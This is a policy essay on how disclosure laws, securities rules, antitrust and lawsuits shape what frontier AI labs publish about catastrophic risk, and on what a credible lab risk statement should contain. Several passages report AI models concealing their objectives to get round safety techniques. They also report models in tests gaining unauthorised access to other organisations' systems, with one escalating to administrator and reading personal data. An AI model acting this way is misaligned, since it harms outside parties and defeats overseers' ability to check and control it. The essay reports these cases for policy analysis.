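The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets binding duties in the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a full safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

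| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main audience for the safety framework | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
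| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU can fine a lab 3 percent of its revenue for giving misleading answers to a formal request for information. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, that is nearly $2 billion, so a lab has a much stronger reason to be truthful with European officials than with Californian readers. But Europeans who want to know whether a lab is careful must mostly trust the AI Office to read the full documents properly.

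### The first accusations

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as highly capable at hacking. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against such a model itself misbehaving, and said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

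California doesn't appear to have fined OpenAI or anyone else under the law. But the dispute shows that when a company's rules have legal force, the company can benefit from drafting them loosely. The ambiguity of OpenAI's rule gave the company a defence, whereas outsiders could have settled the question by reading a clearly written rule.

Other authorities have started asking questions under other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the EU's AI Office asked both companies about agents that had hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents.

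### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic could have made the RSP its official framework under SB 53, but in December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose and said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and the danger that a model sabotages people's work or escapes control.

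California can penalise Anthropic for failing to follow the compliance framework, but breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP probably does not violate that part of the law.

Nathan Calvin of Encode included this in his October list of complaints. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the compliance framework is weaker than the RSP and has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If Calvin is right, the document with legal force is weakest on the danger that Amodei now stresses most, since a lab that uses AI to build better AI does so internally. SB 53 does require a framework to cover internal use, but a company can describe how it thinks about a risk without promising any particular action.

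Amodei replied that Anthropic needed flexibility. SB 53 already allows much of that, because a company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the change and a justification. But it can't ignore the current framework while it considers a new one. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late under a voluntary policy, the delay was a small embarrassment. Under an official framework, it could have been a violation. A cautious lawyer would therefore replace "every three months" with "regularly", which would leave outsiders with no deadline to check.

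Anthropic also has a more innocent explanation. It writes in the RSP that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but isn't designed to be comprehensive. SB 53 requires material on topics such as incident response, which would make the RSP longer and less focused. A company that wants to experiment with ambitious rules may also be more willing to write them down if it can't be fined for falling short. By this argument, having two documents lets the public see ambitious voluntary rules that Anthropic would have left out of a single binding document.

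Both explanations imply that Anthropic promised less in the binding text because that text has legal force. They differ on whether the public lost anything. The public still has some protection, because the ban on misleading statements covers statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk in general. In September, City AM described the RSP as setting out when to slow development, which has been true only in limited circumstances since version 3. If Anthropic itself gave the impression that the policy would force it to slow down, California could in principle treat that as misleading, even though the policy is voluntary.

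### How securities law treats a warning

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it became subject to much older disclosure rules. Before its first public share sale, an American company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the S-1 contains a materially false statement or a misleading omission, investors can sue to recover their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, so if a false statement had cost those buyers a quarter of their money, they could have claimed about $20 billion.

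American courts treat several kinds of statement differently.

- **A risk factor** is a warning about something that could hurt the investment. It can mislead if the company describes as a mere possibility something that has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned of possible data breaches without mentioning a flaw it had already found.
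- **A forecast** usually has special protection if the company adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Congress excluded first share sales from that protection, though courts may still find that clear warnings kept a forecast from misleading anyone.
- **An opinion** isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that it can still mislead if the speaker doesn't really believe it, or leaves out facts that undermine its basis.
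- **Vague praise of oneself**, which lawyers call puffery, is usually safe. In 2019 an appeals court rejected a claim against the insurer Cigna over general statements about its integrity, because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

Anthropic's statement in September that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" is probably close to puffery, meaning praise too vague to sue over. A statement that it had run a particular test on every model before release would be a factual claim, and investors could sue if it was false. Outsiders learn more from the second kind of statement, but securities law, like SB 53, also makes it riskier to get wrong.

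Essays and social media posts fall under a different rule, which covers any statement that could affect investors. Under that rule, investors must show that the speaker lied or was reckless. Amodei's essays therefore carry some legal risk, but an honest mistake in one is much safer than the same mistake in an S-1.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. Journalists had been waiting to see how its lawyers would describe catastrophic risks from AI, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had parodied the risk factors in September. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the real risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus.

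The main sentence on catastrophe says that concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the sentence in full.

The sentence is true, but it would be true even if only two junior employees had ever raised the subject. Readers don't learn whether Anthropic shares the concern or how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Weeks earlier, Evan Hubinger had publicly put the risk of extinction above 10 percent. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei's estimates of the chance of disaster have ranged from 10 to 25 percent. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the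 passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business.

Investors might argue that this wording is a half-truth because it leaves out how worried the company's own experts are. Anthropic could reply that those estimates are personal guesses and that anyone could read them online. A court would probably accept this reply, since it is hard to hide a fact that millions of people have already seen, but the company would then be relying on the informal statements to defend the formal one.

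Elsewhere Anthropic is much more specific. It warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company as saying it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its own development until afterwards. Nobody can slow an acceleration they haven't noticed, so this is a serious admission from a company that wants the world to slow down before AI development runs out of control.

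Anthropic also reports things that have already gone wrong. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One found a password and used it to become an administrator, then changed system settings and read someone's personal information. After the Alphabet case, a lawyer would insist on including these incidents, because Anthropic would have risked a lawsuit if it had warned only that its models might one day break into other people's systems.

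The State of AI, a small news site, argues that a prospectus is worth more than a blog post because the company can be liable for what it contains, whereas existential risk had long been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". The argument is right about statements of fact, such as the break-ins, but less convincing about warnings. A company can be sued for leaving out a risk but almost never for including one that doesn't happen, so lawyers include everything. A listed risk is therefore poor evidence of how likely management thinks it is.

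The warnings are also written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that every harm appears as a possible cost to Anthropic. A cyberattack that hurt a million strangers would matter in the filing mainly because the victims might sue or customers might leave.

Anthropic kept its discretion over safety. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on the cover page that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors have wide discretion over how to strike that balance. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them over it, not members of the public, and shareholders in a listed company must hold at least 2 percent of the shares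 or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The RSP offers no firmer protection, since the board can amend it.

Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Yet the six-week delay and the voluntary 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November went somewhat further than an investor would have expected from this reading. Lawyers drafting a prospectus try to avoid making promises, so it can understate what a company will do, just as an essay can overstate it.

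### Executives' warnings in court

In listing its risks for investors, Anthropic said that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti reports, and that regulators could use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than "less transparent competitors".

The first of these predictions came true within three weeks. On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes their argument that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

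The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny, which reviewed the complaint, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public safety.

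The complaint quotes executives early on. The seventh paragraph contains Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The eighth contains Amodei's 25 percent estimate.

Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements as evidence, and the companies' statements could help show that they knew about the danger. Those statements are much weaker evidence that the companies broke the law. Even if Altman believes that AI will end the world, that doesn't make any particular product illegal, and an estimate of 25 percent is only a guess. The plaintiffs must also show that they themselves lost money or property because of the practices they complain about, which is hard when the worst harm hasn't happened. The hacking incidents are better evidence, and their value doesn't depend on what executives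 have said about extinction.

When Bot Mutiny reported on the case on 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

Meta's leaders have said far less about extinction than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. That may have kept Meta out of the first few paragraphs of the complaint, but the plaintiffs still sued it.

Talking about slowing down is legally risky too. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, mentions a separate lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development. Some of the same companies are therefore defending themselves against both a group that wants them to stop and a group that objects to their slowing down. If Altman publicly agrees with Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, the first group can quote him as admitting the danger and the second as joining a conspiracy.

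### Which way does liability push?

A lab that privately believes its technology is dangerous can say so, deny it, or keep quiet. Liability makes denial much riskier. In 2006 a federal judge found that American tobacco companies had committed fraud over decades, partly because their own research contradicted what they told the public. An AI lab whose researchers write about extinction in internal messages would be in a similar position if its chief executive called the danger a myth. Lansing suggests that Amodei endorsed much of Jacob Coxon's warning in September for this reason, since Anthropic had already filed a draft S-1 that confirmed such concerns. The filing would have made a denial awkward, but Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years before it existed.

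Candour can also help a company in court. A manufacturer that warns customers about a danger has a better defence when an injured customer sues. That defence is much weaker against a bystander who never used the product, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would be bystanders. If they sued, a lab's earlier warnings would mainly prove that it had known about the danger.

So a lawyer who cares only about reducing liability will often recommend saying little. Duties to publish are valuable because they make silence illegal on some subjects. They work less well against vagueness, as the two Anthropic frameworks suggest. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to publish an estimate of the chance of extinction.

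There is little sign so far that the threat of lawsuits has silenced the leading labs. Amodei published his longest proposal for slowing down 18 days after the November suit, and OpenAI's leaders published theirs the same day. But outsiders can't see what lawyers removed, and the prospectus gives some idea of how Anthropic writes when lawyers have more control over the text.

Aviation law offers a partial solution. In the United States, people who sue over a plane crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators collected. Lawmakers could similarly keep the honest probability estimates in a lab's risk reports out of lawsuits, while leaving the lab's test results and incident records available to anyone it harms. The plaintiffs in San Francisco could then use their evidence about the hacking but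 not their most quotable paragraphs.

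## What should a lab's statement contain, and who should sign it?

Peter Barnett, Ryan Greenblatt and Zach Stein-Perlman have each said what they want labs to publish instead of vague assurances. Their requests overlap, but some would be much harder for a lab to meet than others.

### What the three critics want

Barnett's 2023 request is the most demanding. He drafted a statement for labs to adopt, in which a lab admits that it is trying to build AGI and that this "is very dangerous and could cause human extinction". The lab also says it wishes it did not have to do this, gives its reasons, and names the observations that would make it "strongly consider stopping".

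One reader doubted that labs feel any such regret. OpenAI, for example, had written that the benefits of AGI were too great for society to give it up forever. A lab that is glad to be building AGI couldn't honestly sign Barnett's draft, and the public would learn more from its refusal than from a false apology. The draft also has a loophole that Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shares, since a lab can keep its word by strongly considering stopping and then carrying on.

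Greenblatt asked for something more modest, a web page that defines outcomes and gives the leadership's probability for each. In his example, with made-up numbers, leaders put the risk of AI killing more than a billion people at around 10 percent, and the risk of their own lab's AI doing so within five years at around 3 percent. They also give figures for an AI taking over much of the world and for terrorists using AI to kill a billion people. Whenever the lab wrote "catastrophe" elsewhere, it would say what it meant and link to this page.

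Greenblatt would be satisfied even if the numbers were very optimistic, because critics would then have a clear claim to dispute. But his first figure has no end date, so nobody could ever show it was too high.

Stein-Perlman sent Anthropic a list of requests in 2024, choosing it because he thought it was the best lab on safety and the most likely to listen. He tentatively asked it to describe a plausible worst outcome from AI and say how likely it was. An Anthropic employee replied that the company's safety framework already banned uses that could threaten humanity's existence. The employee identified an outcome but gave no probability, and the ban covers what customers do with a model rather than what a model might do by itself.

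In a later comment on Barnett's proposal, Stein-Perlman wrote that a responsible lab should discuss "the crazy situation it's in", the benefits and drawbacks of its options, what it would do in different scenarios, and its views on risk. He thought no lab had done this, and said Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" did not count. He did not think a responsible lab had to pause on its own.

His judgement is slightly harsh, because "Core Views" does describe what Anthropic would do in each of three scenarios. But it doesn't give their probabilities or say what evidence would move the company from one to another, so readers could not tell which response to expect. Anthropic also defended its decision to build large models without seriously comparing it with not building them.

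### A vague sentence, rewritten

Suppose a lab writes, "We take the risk of catastrophe seriously and will slow down if necessary." Each row of the table adds one element, and the middle column, read from top to bottom, is the new statement. All the details are invented.

| Added | New wording | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "By a catastrophe we mean AI causing the deaths of more than a billion people." | They know what the lab is talking about |
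| Probability range | "Our ten most senior leaders put the chance of this before 2036 at 2 to 25 percent, with a median of 10." | They can compare labs, and see whether the estimates change |
| Trigger | "We will stop training more capable models if one of ours copies itself to a computer outside our control." | They know what "if necessary" means |
| Decision-maker | "Our outside evaluator, Jane Smith, decides whether this has happened. Our board decides when training can restart." | They know whom to hold responsible |
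| Date | "Training will stop within 48 hours of her finding, for at least 90 days. We will review this statement by 1 December 2027." | They can tell when the lab is late |
| Way to check | "She can inspect our training records at any time and publish what she finds without our approval." | They don't have to take the lab's word for it |

The first two additions clarify the lab's beliefs but do not restrict what it does. The other four turn "will slow down if necessary" into a commitment. An insincere lab would probably object most to the last one, because it lets someone else expose a broken promise.

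The definition matters because the same word can cover very different events. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is about 50 deaths or serious injuries, while Greenblatt's example starts at a billion deaths. A threshold of a billion excludes a pandemic that kills 100 million people and a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies. A lab should therefore give probabilities for several outcomes.

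The trigger is easy to check but too narrow. A model that hacked another company without copying itself there would not set it off. The lab could add more triggers, or a general clause about comparable incidents, but the clause would restore some of the discretion the rewrite was meant to remove. A lab might also avoid looking for evidence that would force it to stop, which is another reason to let the evaluator inspect its records.

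Naming a person makes it harder for everyone at a company to blame someone else, but the statement should also say who would replace that person if they leave. The 90-day pause is a minimum, and the lab would still need to say what the board must see before training can restart.

Anthropic has set a similar standard itself. It wrote in its June essay that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The company's own offer in that essay was much looser. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so. Because this is a forecast, Anthropic would not strictly be breaking a promise if it carried on after its rivals stopped.

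### Would the numbers mislead people?

One obvious objection to the second row is that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event, so "10 percent" sounds more scientific than it is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who publishes such estimates, calls his own figures "just my guesses". He gives them anyway, in remarks Mowshowitz quotes, because people can check whether their numbers are consistent with each other and adjust them as evidence comes in. Words can mislead too, since one reader may take "a real risk" to mean 1 percent and another 40 percent, and neither will notice the misunderstanding.

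A range is useful if the lab explains what it covers. "2 to 25 percent" could mean that ten leaders disagree, or that each is unsure. In the rewritten statement, it means that the leaders disagree, and readers can't tell how confident each one is.

The opposite worry is that people will take the numbers too seriously. Under American aviation guidance, any failure that would destroy an airliner should have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over the nine years from 2027 to 2035 is about 1.2 percent a year, or 1.3 in a million per hour, which is about 1,300 times the aviation figure. The event would also kill a billion people rather than a few hundred.

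The comparison is crude, because aviation engineers have data on how often parts fail, while the lab's leaders are guessing. But it explains why engineers might find a lab's calm tone bizarre. Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 percent or a 90 percent chance of disaster, the authorities would close it at once.

If a lab's leaders really believe the risk is 10 percent, alarmed readers have understood them correctly. But the lab should say which systems it is worried about, so that readers don't think today's chatbots are about to kill everyone.

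The statement should also give a second number, which none of the three critics requested. An Anthropic-style lab claims that the world is safer with it in the race, so it should estimate the risk both if it continues and if it stops. If its estimates are 10 and 12 percent, respectively, the case for the company depends on a two-point difference between two guesses, and readers can decide how much they trust that difference.

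### Would the first lab to publish lose customers?

One reader of Greenblatt's proposal predicted that a lab would lose a lot of business if it officially announced a 10 percent chance of killing a billion people while a rival dismissed the subject. Regulators might also deal with the honest lab first. Another reader replied that Amodei had already given a frightening estimate in public without obviously losing customers.

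Anthropic's later growth supports the second reader's view, though not conclusively. If a chief executive gives a figure in an interview, a salesperson can describe it as a personal opinion, but can't do that with a page on the company's website. Competitors could also send that page to every customer.

Suppose a lab that publishes alone loses 3 percent of its customers to a silent rival, but loses none if both publish. Each lab does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so neither publishes, even if both would like the public to be better informed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same idea, the prisoner's dilemma, to the decision to slow down, where a lab has much more to lose by going first. If the labs are only publishing a statement on a web page, they could solve the problem by publishing on the same day.

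### Can labs publish together without breaking antitrust law?

Greenblatt suggested a simultaneous release but noted that it might raise antitrust issues. The main relevant American law, section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court could condemn a joint pause in the same way.

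Even if a court did weigh benefits and harms, it might not count safety as a benefit. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected its defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead also points out that firm promises by labs carry a legal risk, because the features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

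A lab that acts alone faces little antitrust risk, because there is no agreement. But whether separate statements can amount to an agreement is already in dispute. On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed the lawsuit mentioned earlier, over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), they rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's September essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. They say the companies made the agreement "in public" and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

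Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite this exchange as evidence that both companies knew the risk and went ahead. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell a lab to avoid even discussing whether coordination is legal, which is bad for the public.

Labs could avoid much of the danger by separating their beliefs from their promises. Publishing their probability estimates on the same day should be much less risky than agreeing to pause, because the estimates don't limit what anyone sells. Labs could reduce the risk further by each sending their estimates separately to an independent body, which would release them all together. Each lab should publish its triggers independently and base them on its own models, as in the rewritten statement. A promise to stop if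 competitors stop is a weaker commitment and looks more like an offer to them.

Labs can also address the government together, since American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition officials. The Department of Justice's *United States' Statement of Interest* describes this protection as "narrow", and the legal text *Chapter IV. What Encompasses Petitioning?* says it doesn't cover anticompetitive acts committed before the government approves them. Labs can therefore jointly ask for a law that would slow them all down, but slowing down together before it passes would be legally risky.

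Federal officials could make the antitrust rules clearer. Anthropic has been asking since 2023 for guidance on how labs may cooperate on safety. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) says the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of the Biden administration and asked for views on new ones in February 2026. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department was still warning AI companies about sharing information and collaborating. But in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on labs to work together to pace development.

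AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. But many wanted guidance, perhaps through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Requesting such a letter seems a sensible first step for a joint publication, because it would require little of the labs and nothing of Congress.

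### Company, chief executive or staff?

The company should sign the trigger and everything below it in the table, with the board's approval, because only the company can promise what it will do. A chief executive can make a promise on its behalf, but if the promise appears in an essay on a personal website, readers may later wonder whether it counted as the company's. Probabilities should come from named leaders or a survey of staff, because a company has no single mind that could estimate them.

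Staff can be more candid than either, but they have less freedom than outsiders may think. The Anthropic employee who answered Stein-Perlman called public writing "absolutely exhausting". Staff must avoid revealing anything confidential, even indirectly, and this employee routinely showed drafts to several colleagues. Readers then treat an honest mistake as a lie. A critic replied that the real difficulty was defending a bad plan. Both may be right, but confidentiality would burden even someone defending a good plan.

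In 2025 two writers on AI safety argued that many researchers join labs to make them safer while privately thinking the race is unacceptable, and that these researchers should say so publicly. The writers said that researchers who would prefer an international ban on building AGI should tell the world, even while they continue their work. They reasoned that countries and companies can coordinate only if each knows that the others want to, and that silence lets people who simply enjoy the job and the salary present themselves as reformers. They wanted the safety community to praise those who speak out and be deeply sceptical of those who join a lab and stay quiet.

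Several lab employees responded by stating their views. One at OpenAI called the race to superintelligence "really bad" and wished the world could coordinate to avoid it. Another opposed a ban but defended the first employee's right to speak. A researcher who makes Anthropic's models more capable thought a global halt lasting decades would be better than the present course, but still considered the work worthwhile because it gave Anthropic more influence.

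The best case against the proposal came from a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who thought a ban was politically hopeless and that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or annoy the managers whom safety staff need to persuade. Companies often require the right to edit podcasts, and an employee who causes trouble may lose permission to give interviews. The researcher accepted that this has a downside, and said the public should assume that anyone representing a large company is not "fully speaking their mind".

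That is a good description of how companies work, but also a reason to worry. Politicians who hear that AI might be catastrophic often ask whether the experts want to stop. If the experts inside labs give only cheerful technical interviews, politicians will reasonably conclude that they don't.

The proposed scepticism towards quiet employees also has a drawback. If a community rewards people for making alarming statements, some will exaggerate, and the statements will become worse evidence of what staff believe. It would be better to ask employees for their honest view, whatever it is, and to ask labs to promise in writing not to punish them for giving it.

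### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The DeepMind researcher had doubted that even 50 lab employees would publicly ask the world to shut everyone down, themselves included. On 28 July 2026, its first day, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter drew signatures from 1,134 people, but this doesn't prove the researcher wrong because the letter is much milder. The signatories want the tools for slowing down and aren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

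That day's list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. Mowshowitz quotes an informal count, which included some later signatures, in which signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Employees who didn't sign weren't necessarily opposed, since many had probably not seen the letter yet.

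Mowshowitz thinks the letter is about as explicit as it could be without losing important signatures. Soares objects to the price of that. The phrase "emerging risks", he says, lets the public think of models that sometimes break out of a test, while signatories can mean machines that replace humanity. He is right that the phrase hides a large disagreement, and the 70 comments that signatories left underneath reveal it:

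- David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly designed attempt to set the pace could do more harm than good.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, while Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China.

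A politician who read only the letter would know that the signatories wanted an option to slow down, but not that some wanted to use it almost immediately. The comments are therefore at least as useful as the joint text. They also include worries about antitrust law. Stephanie Chan of Google said she was signing "in a personal capacity".

Nonprofits and company leaders were involved in the letter as well as staff. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. Altman said that OpenAI helped to shape the wording, Axios reports, and Amodei signed it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said that they did not want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI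 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

OpenAI and Anthropic could easily endorse a letter that asked the government to act. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter urging their own employers to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI. Staff risk more when they make demands of their employer, so their signatures are better evidence of independence. The July letter is better evidence that concern about the speed of AI research extends from junior engineers to chief scientists.

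Jacob Coxon, one of the signatories of the July letter, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. Nobody reading the letter could have told his views from those of a colleague who wanted the tools only as a precaution.

### Recording disagreement and changes

A company's statement should show differences of this kind, which an average would hide. Suppose everyone at one lab puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, while at another lab three quarters of the staff say 1 percent and the rest say 37 percent. Both labs can truthfully report an average of 10 percent, but a quarter of the second lab's staff think the company is taking an appalling risk. Outsiders would want to know who those people are and why they think so. If most of them work on alignment, the average is very misleading.

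The US Federal Reserve offers a useful model for publishing disagreement. Four times a year it publishes a chart in which each senior official's interest rate forecast appears as an unnamed dot. When its committee votes on rates, it names the members who voted against the decision. A lab could similarly survey its staff anonymously, publish every answer along with the exact question, and group the results by type of work. When the board approves a safety policy or an important release, any director who votes against it could publish a short dissent.

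Anonymity would be hard to protect in a small team, so the lab would need to combine some groups. It should also let an outside body run the survey, because staff may otherwise give the answer they think their managers want. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 also illustrates how much the choice of answer options can affect the result.

A lab should keep every old version of its statement online. For each change, it should show the old wording beside the new, with the date, the reason and the names of those who approved the change. It should list all changes that weaken a promise, even those it considers minor. Anthropic failed to do this when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024.

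A lab should also publish its new probabilities next to its old ones and explain any changes. After the July letter, Kokotajlo revised his estimates of how AI development might go. He showed the old and new estimates together, in different colours, and explained that the letter was the main reason for the change. A lab that did this every year should say how many of the respondents had answered before, because if its most worried researchers resign, the average estimate of risk will fall even though nobody has become less worried.
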